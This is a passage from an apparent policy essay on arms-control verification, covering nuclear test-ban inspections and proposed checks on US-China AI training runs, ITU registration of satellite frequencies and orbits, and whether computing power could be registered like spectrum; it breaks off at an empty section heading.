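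Their model puts a number on the first requirement. In each round, a state that arms in secret pays a cost k and has a chance λ of obtaining the weapon. As in the earlier test-ban game, d is the weight a government gives to the next round, and p is the chance that the other side detects the attempt. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the cheat gains by obtaining the weapon, compared with its position once the deal has collapsed. The deal can deter cheating if

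d[λ + p(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

The left side is the most the cheater can lose, weighted by the chance that either an inspector or the finished weapon reveals the cheating. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. With d = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and S = 2, p must be at least 0.39 if G is 10 and at least 0.66 if G is 15.

The second requirement sets a maximum level of access. As access increases, the inspecting state learns more that would help it in a conflict, until it would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. Suppose this happens when access is enough to raise p to 0.5. With G at 10, any level of access that puts p between 0.39 and 0.5 works. With G at 15, no level works, and the two states arm although both would have preferred a deal.

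If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could become so transparent that any cheating would certainly be detected. This result assumes that a state can achieve little in one round before its rival responds. That assumption would fail for AI if a developer could finish a decisive training run before other governments had time to react.

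The historical evidence is strongest for Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. The office that hid those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either would have helped the United States, which was trying to have him overthrown and had placed spies in the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at sites like these. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

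Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which inspectors would have had to check. Britain's naval staff feared that inspectors would discover how little war material Britain had in stock. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

In the 1980s negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors access to one Soviet missile plant. A sensor there showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

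That case also exposes a weakness in the theory. Although their factories held the same secrets as before, Soviet leaders became more willing to accept inspectors, partly because they had concluded that their generals were protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength. If the danger of disclosure depends on such judgments, it is hard to separate from domestic politics, which Coe and Vaynman treat as secondary. In a 2026 book, summarized in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leaders or social unrest can make agreements possible.

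The article's cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem was evidently present in some very large arms races, but that figure doesn't measure how often the problem was decisive. The 1963 talks are not among the cases and fit the theory only partly, since Khrushchev's quarrel with China mattered too.

### The inspections in the CTBT

The CTBT contains much of what the negotiators of 1963 couldn't agree on. It puts each inspection request to a vote instead of setting an annual quota. Any member state may request an inspection, using data from the monitoring network or its own lawfully obtained technical evidence. An Executive Council of 51 states must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 must vote in favor, so 22 states can block a request by opposing it or abstaining. If the Council approves, the suspected state may not refuse,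 and the team should arrive within six days of the request.

The team may search one continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, no more than 50 kilometers across in any direction. It has 60 days, which the Council can extend by up to 70. The team needs to work quickly because some of the evidence disappears. Aftershocks die away, and argon-37, a radioactive gas that a nuclear explosion produces in the surrounding rock, loses half its activity every 35 days. According to CTBTO's *Testing the CTBT Final Verification Measure* (2023), the organization's director-general reports the team's findings, and the Council then judges whether the state has violated the treaty.

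The treaty protects secrets through "managed access". The host may cover sensitive equipment and limit measurements to those relevant to a nuclear explosion. It may also close off sites of up to 4 square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total, which is 5 percent of the largest area a team can search. In return, it must try to show by other means that nothing forbidden took place there. If the team can demonstrate that it needs to enter a closed site, the host must let some of its members in.

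These rules suit inspections requested soon after an event whose location is well known. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two Lop Nur signals are too far apart to fit in one inspection area, and no argon-37 would have been left to find by the time the United States made its accusation public.

No one can request such an inspection yet because the treaty is not in force (Oleson, 2015, *On-site inspections*). The institutions that would run it don't exist either. The conference of member states, which elects the Executive Council, holds its first session within 30 days after the treaty enters into force (CTBTO). The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also requires that session to approve the list of equipment inspectors may use.

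In the meantime, the CTBTO has practiced inspections in large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and scheduled a third in Namibia for October and November 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025). The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites without waiting for the treaty. Civil society groups made a similar proposal in 2005, and some governments dismissed it as premature.

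### What inspectors would want from a data center

An inspector at a test site looks for gas, aftershocks and disturbed ground, which have little value in themselves. In a data center, the best evidence of how the chips have been used is the developer's code, training data and weights, which are also its most valuable secrets. Concern about commercial secrets can be enough to block an inspection scheme. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for companies' proprietary information.

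In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) write that AI proposals often mix two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian nuclear program remains civilian, while arms control inspectors check whether rival states are complying with an agreement. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need elements of both, because each government would be checking its rival, mostly on the premises of private companies.

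The assessments of readiness in this table come from Scher and Thiergart.

| What inspectors would use | What else it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Total capacity, and the layout of a site that a rival might want to sabotage | Possible now, with physical access |
| Chips that report their location | The general location of each chip | Requires chips that better resist tampering |
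| Usage logs | Research priorities, customer demand, the timing of the next model | Requires a way to check the logs |
| Samples of computation, run again | Code, data and possibly weights | Requires a data center that both sides trust |
| Limits on the links between groups of chips | The layout of the cluster | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors attached to chips | In principle, only the answer to an agreed question | Under two years to design and test one version |

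Counting chips requires no new science. Inspectors would visit declared data centers, record the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This would miss chips that a government never declared, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factories that make them. The supply chain is narrow enough that this is more promising than searching for secret data centers.

A chip can also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature made with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the server sent its message comes from at most about 100 kilometers away. But if someone extracts the key, another device near the server can reply in place of a chip that is far away.

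The chip-hour accounting described earlier works only if the operator's usage logs are true. To check them, a verifier could pick entries at random, repeat the computation and compare the results. If the operator has falsified a fraction f of the logged time and every repeat exposes a false entry, n samples will catch it with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

In the cluster described earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take up about 32 percent of the chip-hours in 90 days, and ten samples would have a 98 percent chance of finding it. If the operator spread the run over so many clusters that it took up only 2 percent of their combined chip-hours, ten samples would have an 18 percent chance, and the verifier would need 194 to get back to 98 percent. Each sample might expose code and data from honest work, so the sites best able to hide a run would also have to reveal the most to show that they weren't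 hiding one.

Limiting the links between chips avoids much of this disclosure, because it prevents a large training run instead of trying to recognize one. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones outside. Answering a user's question requires sending only text, while chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second would take more than two days, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. The same link could carry millions of tokens of text every second. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the code. However, developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which makes this limit less effective.

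Interviews and whistleblower programs are another source of information. Scher and Thiergart expect both to work well, and both have strong precedents. But an engineer who can explain what a cluster was doing can also reveal how the company trains its models.

Most of the methods they examine still need years of research, but they remain hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology if governments have the political will. An agreement made soon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one made after the technology had matured. If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments may lack the will for this because greater access exposes more secrets.

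### A US-China duty to declare large training runs

Daley argues that solving one of these problems in AI can make another worse. Daley uses a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on specified chips, and to prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. National law requires laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A secretariat controlled by both governments compares limited reports with chip inventories and asks for managed access if something looks wrong. The governments decide beforehand which breaches are serious and what the consequences will be.

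Under the agreement, each government gets warning of what the other is about to do and remains free to do the same, since nothing is capped. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a cap but a more plausible one, so long as neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that expected this and thought it was ahead would lose by giving warning. Daley assumes a bargain is possible and doesn't try to prove it.

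Detailed records give more assurance of compliance but reveal more about each country's AI work. If the governments agree to share less, some doubt remains. Better AI tools for analyzing the records help inspectors find violations, but also help them infer things the host never meant to disclose. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

For example, suppose China agrees to share minute-by-minute power readings from its large clusters, believing that they reveal little beyond whether a large training run is under way. A year later, American analysts learn to estimate a model's size and training method from the same readings. China then insists on sharing only hourly averages, which no longer show clearly whether a run is taking place, and critics in Washington say the agreement has become impossible to verify.

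The argument is convincing for general-purpose records like these, which reveal more as analysis improves, but less so for verification in general. Better seismology helped the United States reduce its demand from about 20 inspections to seven, and the missile sensor of the 1980s gave inspectors an answer without a factory tour. In both cases, better technology reduced disclosure by letting the verifier ask for less. But one drawback in Daley's example would remain even with perfect technology. A declaration warns a rival that a large run is coming, and giving that warning is the purpose of the agreement.

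### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography can solve part of the problem. A developer can publish a short code, called a hash, computed from its complete usage log. The hash doesn't reveal the log, but any later change to the log would change the hash, so the developer can't rewrite its records without being detected. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could also prove that the log obeys a rule, such as a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, without showing the log to anyone.

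The proof applies only to what is in the log. A developer can give a valid proof about false records, or leave a building full of chips out of the log. Hardware would therefore have to record what the chips do. In one group of designs, which its proponents call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a secure processor beside each AI chip takes snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can connect to. An enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think developers could retrofit one version to existing chips, but inspectors would still have to find the chips that lacked it.

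Nvidia was already selling one component, "Confidential Computing", when Scher and Thiergart wrote. It creates a sealed environment inside a chip where two parties could run only code that both had approved, without either seeing the other's data. A foreign government could use it to test a model without getting the weights. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of such tests soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state, which would have the hardware in its own buildings and unlimited time to attack it. Keeping one company's data from another does not show that the product is secure enough for an arms control agreement.

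Each government would also have to trust the device. A processor that can read a chip's memory and cut its connections would be well suited to espionage or sabotage if its maker had left a backdoor in it. The two governments would need to inspect its design and manufacture together, as American and Soviet scientists did when they measured test explosions in 1988. Panda expects politics to remain the main obstacle, as it was in nuclear verification.

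The negotiators of 1963 considered a simpler device of this kind, a sealed, automatic seismic station known as a "black box", which Soviet and American scientists had discussed. It would record ground motion on Soviet territory and little else. Khrushchev offered three and agreed to move two of them at Kennedy's request. In July 1963 he refused all inspections but still accepted the boxes. Kennedy's science adviser, however, had warned that too little was known about Soviet earthquakes for the boxes to replace inspections, and the American government continued to insist on sending inspectors.

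## How radio frequencies and orbital positions are assigned

Governments routinely send the ITU the technical details of satellites they haven't built yet, even governments that would never admit inspectors to a weapons laboratory. They do this for their own benefit, since other governments can avoid interfering with a satellite only if they know where it will be and which frequencies it will use. The ITU therefore works mainly through a public register of declarations, and the disputes are about who may register what, and when.

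### One satellite's path to the register

Suppose a Kenyan company wants to sell internet access across East Africa from a geostationary satellite at 40 degrees east. It first needs a band open to that use. A table in the Radio Regulations divides the frequencies from 8.3 kHz to 3,000 GHz among more than forty services, such as broadcasting, air navigation and satellite links, with differences between three world regions. Engineers call this division allocation, and it applies to services rather than individual users. Some services have only secondary status in a band, so they must not interfere with the primary ones and can't claim protection from them.

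Kenya's government has to file a coordination request with the ITU, because the company can't apply itself. The request gives the satellite's position, frequencies and other technical details. The date on which the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau receives the complete request fixes Kenya's place in the queue and starts a seven-year time limit. The Bureau then has four months to check the request against the rules and identify the networks it might affect, according to *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination* (Karina, 2024). Other governments have four more months to comment.

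In many bands, the Bureau identifies the affected networks by listing the satellites within about six to eight degrees of the new one. In other bands, it calculates how much the new satellite would add to the background noise in other receivers. If the increase is more than 6 percent, the two governments have to negotiate. This threshold is cautious, because interference at that level is about 17 times weaker than the existing noise.

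Suppose the list contains a French satellite at 42 degrees east and one at 38 degrees that India has filed for but not launched. Kenya must seek agreement with both countries because they filed earlier. It could offer to aim its beams away from their customers, use less power, divide the band with them or move a degree along the ring. The ITU explains that Kenya and the earlier filers must all make every effort to overcome the difficulty, a rule meant to let newcomers in.

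Kenya then notifies the Bureau of the final design, and the Bureau enters it in the Master International Frequency Register. India's refusal to agree doesn't necessarily block the entry. The Bureau may calculate that harmful interference is unlikely and record the satellite anyway. If it doesn't, Kenya can still ask for an entry if it shows that it tried to coordinate and accepts that it must end any harmful interference it causes.

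Finally, Kenya must bring the satellite into use before the seven years run out. For a geostationary network, a satellite that can work on the declared frequencies must stay at the declared position for 90 days in a row. If Kenya misses the deadline, it loses its place and has to start again behind everyone who filed in the meantime.

### Protection without ownership

An entry in the Register gives a satellite international recognition and protection, in the words of Loo (2018), an ITU official. In practice, other governments must take the satellite into account when they assign frequencies, to avoid causing it harmful interference. Kenya's right at 40 degrees east covers only particular frequencies with particular technical characteristics, and it depends on use, so Kenya doesn't own the position. If the satellite fails, Kenya can suspend the entry and leave the position empty for up to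 three years while it finds a replacement.

The queue alone would not protect geostationary satellites from the thousands that now fly below them. A signal weakens with the square of distance, so a satellite 550 kilometers up delivers about 4,200 times as much power per square meter as one transmitting equally strongly from 35,800 kilometers. The Radio Regulations therefore limit what a whole low-orbit system may deliver to a dish aimed at the geostationary ring. The measure is equivalent power flux density, or EPFD:

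EPFD = the sum, over all satellites in the system, of g × P/(4πd²).

P is the power a satellite would need to transmit as strongly in every direction as it does toward the dish, and d is its distance from the dish. The factor g, between 0 and 1, is the dish's sensitivity in the satellite's direction compared with straight ahead. For a low satellite far off to the side, g might be 1/10,000, which would reduce a signal 4,200 times as strong as the wanted one to less than half the wanted signal's strength. That is still too much interference, so low satellites also have to transmit less power. When a low satellite crosses the line between the dish and the geostationary satellite, g rises to 1, and the operator usually switches off the low satellite's beam and serves its customers from another satellite.

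These limits protect users who never negotiated with the low-orbit operator, including owners of dishes installed long before its network existed. But the assumptions behind the limits become outdated. In January 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites in the United States, temporarily waived the EPFD limits for SpaceX's Starlink network, according to ISS Tracker's *FCC approves 7,500 additional Starlink satellites*. The Radio Regulations let a government accept stronger signals on its own territory, but not on behalf of its neighbors.

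### First come, first served, or a place for everyone

Kenya's imaginary satellite went through the procedure that the ITU calls "first come, first served". The argument for this procedure is that it is efficient, because nobody has to predict demand decades ahead, positions go to governments with an actual project, and gaps in the ring fill as needs arise. But a country that acquires satellites late has to fit in around countries that acquired them earlier.

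Eight countries on or near the equator rejected that outcome in December 1976. In the Bogotá Declaration, Brazil, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary ring above their territory and said that anyone who wanted to keep a satellite there would need their permission. They argued that the ring exists because of the Earth's gravity and so is a natural resource of the countries beneath it. They also argued that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation didn't apply, since the treaty doesn't define where outer space begins.

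The gravity argument is poor physics, because the mass of the whole planet holds a satellite in orbit, not the strip of land under it. The treaty does lack a definition of where space begins, but the boundaries that states and lawyers usually discuss are around 100 kilometers up, far below 35,800. The signatories had a stronger argument when they complained that a rule of free access, applied among countries with very unequal technology, let a few of them occupy the ring. Other governments rejected the claim to sovereignty and kept launching satellites without asking permission.

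They conceded something to the complaint about access. The ITU's basic treaty now asks members to consider the needs of developing countries and "the geographical situation of particular countries". More concretely, the ITU reserves some bands in advance. A plan for television satellites gives most countries in Europe, Africa and the Middle East ten channels at one orbital position, and most in Asia and the Pacific twelve. A conference adopted this plan early in 1977, so its preparation had begun before the Declaration. Conferences in 1985 and 1988 produced a second plan, which gives every member reserved capacity for other satellite links. These reservations have no expiry date.

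Few countries have used their national allotments. Morozova and colleagues reported in about 2021 that some 10 of roughly 190 were in use. The plans set the technical details decades ago and allow less bandwidth than a modern satellite can carry. Each allotment covers one country's territory, although a satellite usually needs a regional market to pay for itself. The Kenyan company, for example, couldn't serve Uganda and Tanzania from an allotment designed for Kenya alone.

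The reservations can still be useful despite the low figure, because a government with a guaranteed place can wait until it can afford a satellite without losing that place to earlier filers. But the plans guaranteed only access to a position, and most of these countries lacked the money and customers to use one. The plans also keep capacity from people who could use it now. The ITU has reduced this problem by letting countries register additional uses in the planned bands, as long as they don't interfere with the reserved ones.

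### Paper satellites

Because priority depends on filing date, anyone who files early gains an advantage, even without a satellite. Between 1988 and 1990 the Pacific kingdom of Tonga, with about 100,000 people and no space program, filed for 16 geostationary positions. A private company, Tongasat, planned to rent them to foreign operators. Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that then carried much of the world's satellite traffic, protested that Tonga was speculating in a common resource. Tonga gave up most of the claims, kept six positions and offered them for about $2 million a year each. In 1993 it quarreled with Indonesia, which had let an operator put a satellite at a position Tonga claimed, and the two countries had to negotiate a settlement.

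Tonga had not broken any rules. Larger countries also filed for more than they needed, partly as insurance against failed negotiations with their neighbors. Engineers call these excess filings "paper satellites". Each one adds work for later filers, who have to coordinate with a network that may never exist.

The ITU responded by requiring proof of a real project and charging governments a fee to process most filings. Under a footnote on broadcasting satellites, reproduced by APT, the Asia-Pacific telecommunications body, the Bureau cancels the publication and the corresponding Register entry if a government doesn't pay. The fees cover administrative costs and are typically some tens of thousands of Swiss francs for a geostationary network. They discourage frivolous filings but are far smaller than the rent Tonga was asking.

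The "due diligence" rule of 1997 requires a government to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch company and give the contract dates. This requirement is harder for speculators to meet than a fee. But according to Morozova and colleagues, the government can submit the information up to 30 days after the seven-year period ends, so a paper satellite can hold up the queue for all seven years before any contract details are due.

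The deadline for bringing a satellite into use is the main check on holding orbital positions without using them, but operators learned to get around that too. Some moved an old satellite to a new position for a short time, declared the filing in use and moved the satellite on to the next position. The 90-day rule, adopted in 2012, slowed this practice. Since 2015 governments have also had to disclose where a satellite was before, and the Bureau can question a claim when reliable information contradicts it. Together these measures have made it difficult to hold a geostationary position indefinitely without a satellite, but they have done much less to reduce the years of delay before the deadline.

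### Milestones for constellations

The original deadline, seven years after filing, meant almost nothing for low-orbit systems, because a single satellite kept in orbit for 90 days could secure the rights to a constellation of thousands. In 2019 governments meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh agreed to add milestones in certain bands, the ITU announced. Operators in these bands must deploy 10 percent of a constellation within 9 years of filing, 50 percent within 12 and all of it within 14.

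An operator that misses a milestone keeps rights only in proportion to what it has launched, SpaceNews reported. At the first milestone it may keep at most ten times the number of satellites it has deployed, at the second twice that number, and at the third only those in orbit. If a company files for 1,000 satellites and has 60 in orbit in year 9, its claim shrinks to 600.

An ITU table of early results, last updated in April 2025, lists seven entries that had met the 10 percent milestone and five that had missed it. Two of the five, filed by Liechtenstein, had one satellite in orbit out of 288, and an exception in the rule applied to them. Several entries barely passed, including one with 442 satellites out of 4,408 and another with 77 out of 774. SpaceX made the filing with 442 satellites through Norway. It had thousands of satellites in orbit by then, so 442 is probably the number declared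 for the milestone, not the size of the fleet.

The ITU's deadlines evidently matter to satellite operators, since those that run late ask for extensions. In July 2026 the ITU rejected Globalstar's request for more time for a fleet licensed through France, according to SatNews' *ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet* (2026). The company had pleaded force majeure, an event beyond its control, according to Forrester's *ITU denies Globalstar request for extra time* (2026). By October Open Cosmos, a British satellite company, was asking for an extra year after missing its deployment milestones, according to SatNews' *Open Cosmos Seeks One-Year ITU Regulatory Extension After Missing Constellation Deployment Milestones* (2026).

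The milestones do less to discourage exaggeration. Suppose an operator expects to launch 5,000 satellites but files for 50,000. It ends up with the rights to whatever it has deployed by year 14, as it would have if it had filed honestly, so it loses very little by exaggerating. In the meantime it has priority for ten times as many satellites as it expects to launch, and if its plans grow, it already has a place in the queue.

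### Filings for hundreds of thousands of satellites

In the last week of December 2025, China filed for more than 200,000 satellites. Two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 96,714 each, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which called them the largest constellation filings on record. Rwanda, however, had filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021. Hill reports in *Weekly Wrap* that the institute behind the two Chinese constellations was registered only on December 30 and had no website, and asks whether the filing process needs a review.

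Forrester (2026), in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, reports that by June 2026 China had filed for a total of 244,000 satellites and had fewer than 2,000 in orbit. Anyone who later wants the same frequencies and orbits has to coordinate with China first. Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, argues that the scale alone shows China doesn't plan to deploy them all any time soon. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish bad faith, because an operator with serious plans for 10,000 satellites would also have reason to ask for far more.

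American companies have asked for comparable numbers. In January 2026 the FCC raised its authorization for second-generation Starlink satellites to 15,000 and put off a decision on the rest of SpaceX's request. Jewett (2026) reports in *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation* that SpaceX requested 100,000 more in July for a third generation. That month Canales (2026) wrote in *1.7 Million Satellites* that all companies' filings totaled about 1.7 million satellites, compared with about 14,500 in orbit.

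The biggest request was for Starmind, SpaceX's plan for solar-powered satellites that would serve as AI data centers. The FCC approved up to one million of them on November 25, 2026. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deployment milestones and from the bond that licensees forfeit if they miss them, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC set milestones anyway, and *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists them. They use the ITU's intervals, counted from the date of approval. The dates for CTC-1 below assume that the ITU milestones apply to its bands.

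| Milestone | CTC-1 (filed December 2025) | Starmind (approved November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite, year 7 | December 2032 | November 2033 |
| 10 percent, year 9 | About 9,700 by December 2034 | 100,000 by November 2035 |
| 50 percent, year 12 | About 48,400 by December 2037 | 500,000 by November 2038 |
| All, year 14 | 96,714 by December 2039 | 1,000,000 by November 2040 |

If SpaceX only just met the second-to-last Starmind deadline, it would have to launch nearly 700 satellites a day for two years to meet the last one. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that the company had a little over 11,000 in orbit in November and that the authorization doesn't specify whether it must launch the full million. Such milestones normally limit how much of its authorization a company may keep, but don't require it to build the rest.

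Starmind also shows how little of such a system a radio regulator can control. The satellites will communicate mainly by laser, at frequencies around 200,000 GHz, far above the 3,000 GHz limit of the Radio Regulations. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX may use radio only for backup and emergency control. The company can't claim protection from interference and must stop transmitting if it causes any. The license grants few radio rights, but it came with approval for a million satellites. Astronomers objected to the effect on the night sky, and others objected to the risk of collisions and the pollution from satellites burning up in the atmosphere. According to Smith, the FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

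### Why low orbits have no slots

Operators want low orbits because the signal has a shorter distance to travel. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, compared with roughly four thousandths of a second for a satellite at 550 kilometers. ESPI's *Space Spectrum Management* (2023) lists video calls, online games and high-frequency trading among the services that need the shorter delay.

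But a satellite at that height circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and is in view from any one place for only a few minutes at a time. To serve Kenya around the clock, an operator needs a constellation of satellites, each of which spends most of its time above other countries. So nobody can reserve part of low orbit for Kenya the way the ITU's plans reserve a position for it on the ring. Morozova and colleagues point out that no plan covers these orbits and that the best of them will go to whoever arrives first.

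Two geostationary satellites two degrees apart stay two degrees apart, so their operators can agree once on how to avoid interference. But satellites from two low-orbit constellations keep crossing the same patch of sky. Many times a day, two of them line up as seen from a customer's dish, and either one operator has to switch to another satellite or both have to divide the band until the satellites move apart.

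Physical crowding is a minor concern on the geostationary ring but matters more in low orbit. If N satellites moved at random through a layer of volume V, the number of close approaches per second would be about N²Av/(2V), where v is their average relative speed and A is the area of a circle whose radius is the distance that counts as close. In a layer 50 kilometers thick around an altitude of 550 kilometers, with a relative speed of 10 kilometers a second, 10,000 satellites would pass within a kilometer of one another about 4,500 times a day. Because the number grows with the square of N, 100,000 satellites would do so about 450,000 times a day. Actual numbers are far lower because operators arrange their satellites in orderly patterns and steer them out of danger. How many satellites fit therefore depends on how well operators steer them and whether they share their plans. The Register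 does not record how much room is left.

The geostationary ring has separate positions that can be listed by longitude. In low orbit, the ITU can record who filed for which altitude and frequencies, but these claims overlap. Each additional constellation makes the orbit slightly worse for everyone rather than taking a particular operator's place.

### Should anyone own a frequency?

Both of the ITU's methods give positions away for free. The economist Ronald Coase criticized the same practice in American broadcasting in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). At the time, the FCC gave free licenses to the applicants it judged most deserving, on the theory that spectrum was too scarce to leave to the market. Coase replied that nearly everything of value is scarce, including land and labor, which people ration by price. He argued that stations had drowned one another out in the 1920s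 because nobody had enforceable rights. If a government defined the rights clearly and let people trade them, he reasoned, the users who valued them most would buy them.

Suppose a broadcaster earns $5 million a year from a frequency and a telephone company could earn $8 million. If the broadcaster sells the frequency for $6.5 million a year, each is $1.5 million a year better off. If the regulator had given the frequency to the telephone company instead, the broadcaster couldn't have afforded to buy it, so the telephone company ends up with it either way. As long as the two can bargain easily, the first assignment affects who gets the money but not who uses the frequency. Regulators took decades to accept this view. The FCC held its first spectrum auction in 1994, and many other countries now auction frequencies for mobile phones.

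Tonga's rentals look less objectionable on this reasoning, since they moved positions from a country that couldn't use them to companies that could. The flaw was that filing was free, so the profit went to whoever filed first. An auction would remove that profit. But the equatorial states of 1976 would have found an auction even worse than the queue, because richer countries could outbid them for every position. Governments would also have to agree on who receives the money. Bargaining is harder across borders too. Kenya can negotiate with two neighbors on the geostationary ring, but a constellation affects every country it passes over, and no world court is in place to enforce the deals.

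The legal scholar Yochai Benkler raised a more basic objection in *Overcoming Agoraphobia* (1998) and later work. Radio waves pass through one another undamaged. Interference is a receiver's failure to separate two signals, and a better receiver may be able to separate them. How much people can communicate therefore depends on their equipment and how well it works together, so spectrum is not a fixed stock, like land, that somebody must divide.

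A standard formula from information theory supports the point. The most data a channel can carry per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the width of the band, S is the strength of the signal and N is that of the noise, including other people's transmissions. In a band 20 MHz wide, a signal 100 times stronger than the noise can carry 133 million bits a second. At ten times the noise it can carry 69 million, and at equal strength still 20 million. A neighbor's transmission reduces what gets through without necessarily destroying it, and an antenna that picks out the wanted direction can win back much of the loss.

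Benkler therefore wanted regulators to open bands to everyone and set rules for devices, such as limits on power and a duty to share. Wi-Fi is the best evidence for this approach. Billions of Wi-Fi devices share bands that nobody owns, and they listen before they transmit. But Wi-Fi signals are weak and rarely carry beyond a building or two, so most users are too far apart to interfere with each other. Mobile networks and broadcasters, which have to cover long distances reliably, still rely mostly on exclusive licenses. Benkler's commons also needs a government as much as Coase's market does, because the open bands depend on a regulator to set power limits and keep stronger transmitters out.

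The two men agreed more than their conclusions suggest. Coase also wrote that a license really grants permission to operate equipment in a certain way. They disagreed about whether exclusive rights are the cheapest way to prevent interference between equipment, and the answer depends on the orbit. A geostationary position is easy to define, rent or sell because it is fixed and has a few known neighbors. Two constellations that share a band have to avoid interfering with each other from minute to minute, and owning a frequency would not settle which satellite should stop transmitting when their paths cross.

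## Whether computing power can be registered and allocated like spectrum

The ITU's Register is useful even where it is incomplete, because each entry describes an orbital position that no other position can replace. If Kenya has filed for certain frequencies at 40 degrees east, operators of nearby satellites can plan around that satellite even if another at 100 degrees west is unregistered. A register of AI chips would lack this advantage, because a developer with something to hide could train on any chips that were fast and numerous enough. One large unregistered batch could therefore defeat the purpose of listing the rest.

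How far the comparison holds depends on what governments try to register.

| | What identifies it | Can another unit replace it? | Can the holder copy it? | Can the holder save it for later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital slot and its frequencies | Longitude and frequency | Rarely | No | No |
| AI chip | Serial number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rented computing time | The provider's billing records | Yes | No | No |
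| Weights | The contents of the file | Yes, any copy will do | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes |

Of chips, computing time and model weights, chips are the most like orbital slots, because each chip has a serial number and only an advanced factory can make more. But chips of the same type are interchangeable, and they work just as well in another country. Rented computing time is even less tied to a place, since a developer can switch providers, though it resembles airtime in that an unused hour is lost. Weights remain after training ends, and they hold the result of all the chip-hours that went into it. A hash can identify the weights file, but changing one weight very slightly produces a different hash and practically the same model.

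### Four properties and a comparison with uranium

Several proposals for registering compute build on four properties that Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Compute is detectable, because a large cluster needs thousands of chips, a big building and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and look up how fast they run. Finally, a few companies dominate its supply. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centers, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in turn depended on circuit-printing machines made only by the Dutch company ASML.

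Data and algorithms do worse by these measures, because anyone can copy them once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

The paper compared AI training with uranium enrichment. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or, with more enrichment, bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centers use the chips to produce models of varying ability. Governments have managed the nuclear risk for decades, largely by keeping and checking records of who has the material and where it goes. Chips looked easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporters restrict.

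Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison between chips and uranium was inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge, because it does the processing and is not the material being processed. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves an enrichment plant, and a shortfall suggests that someone has diverted some. But a training run leaves the chips unchanged, so counting them afterwards doesn't show what they were used for. A stolen bomb design is also of little use without fissile material, whereas published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the expensive training.

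### How the four properties look in 2026

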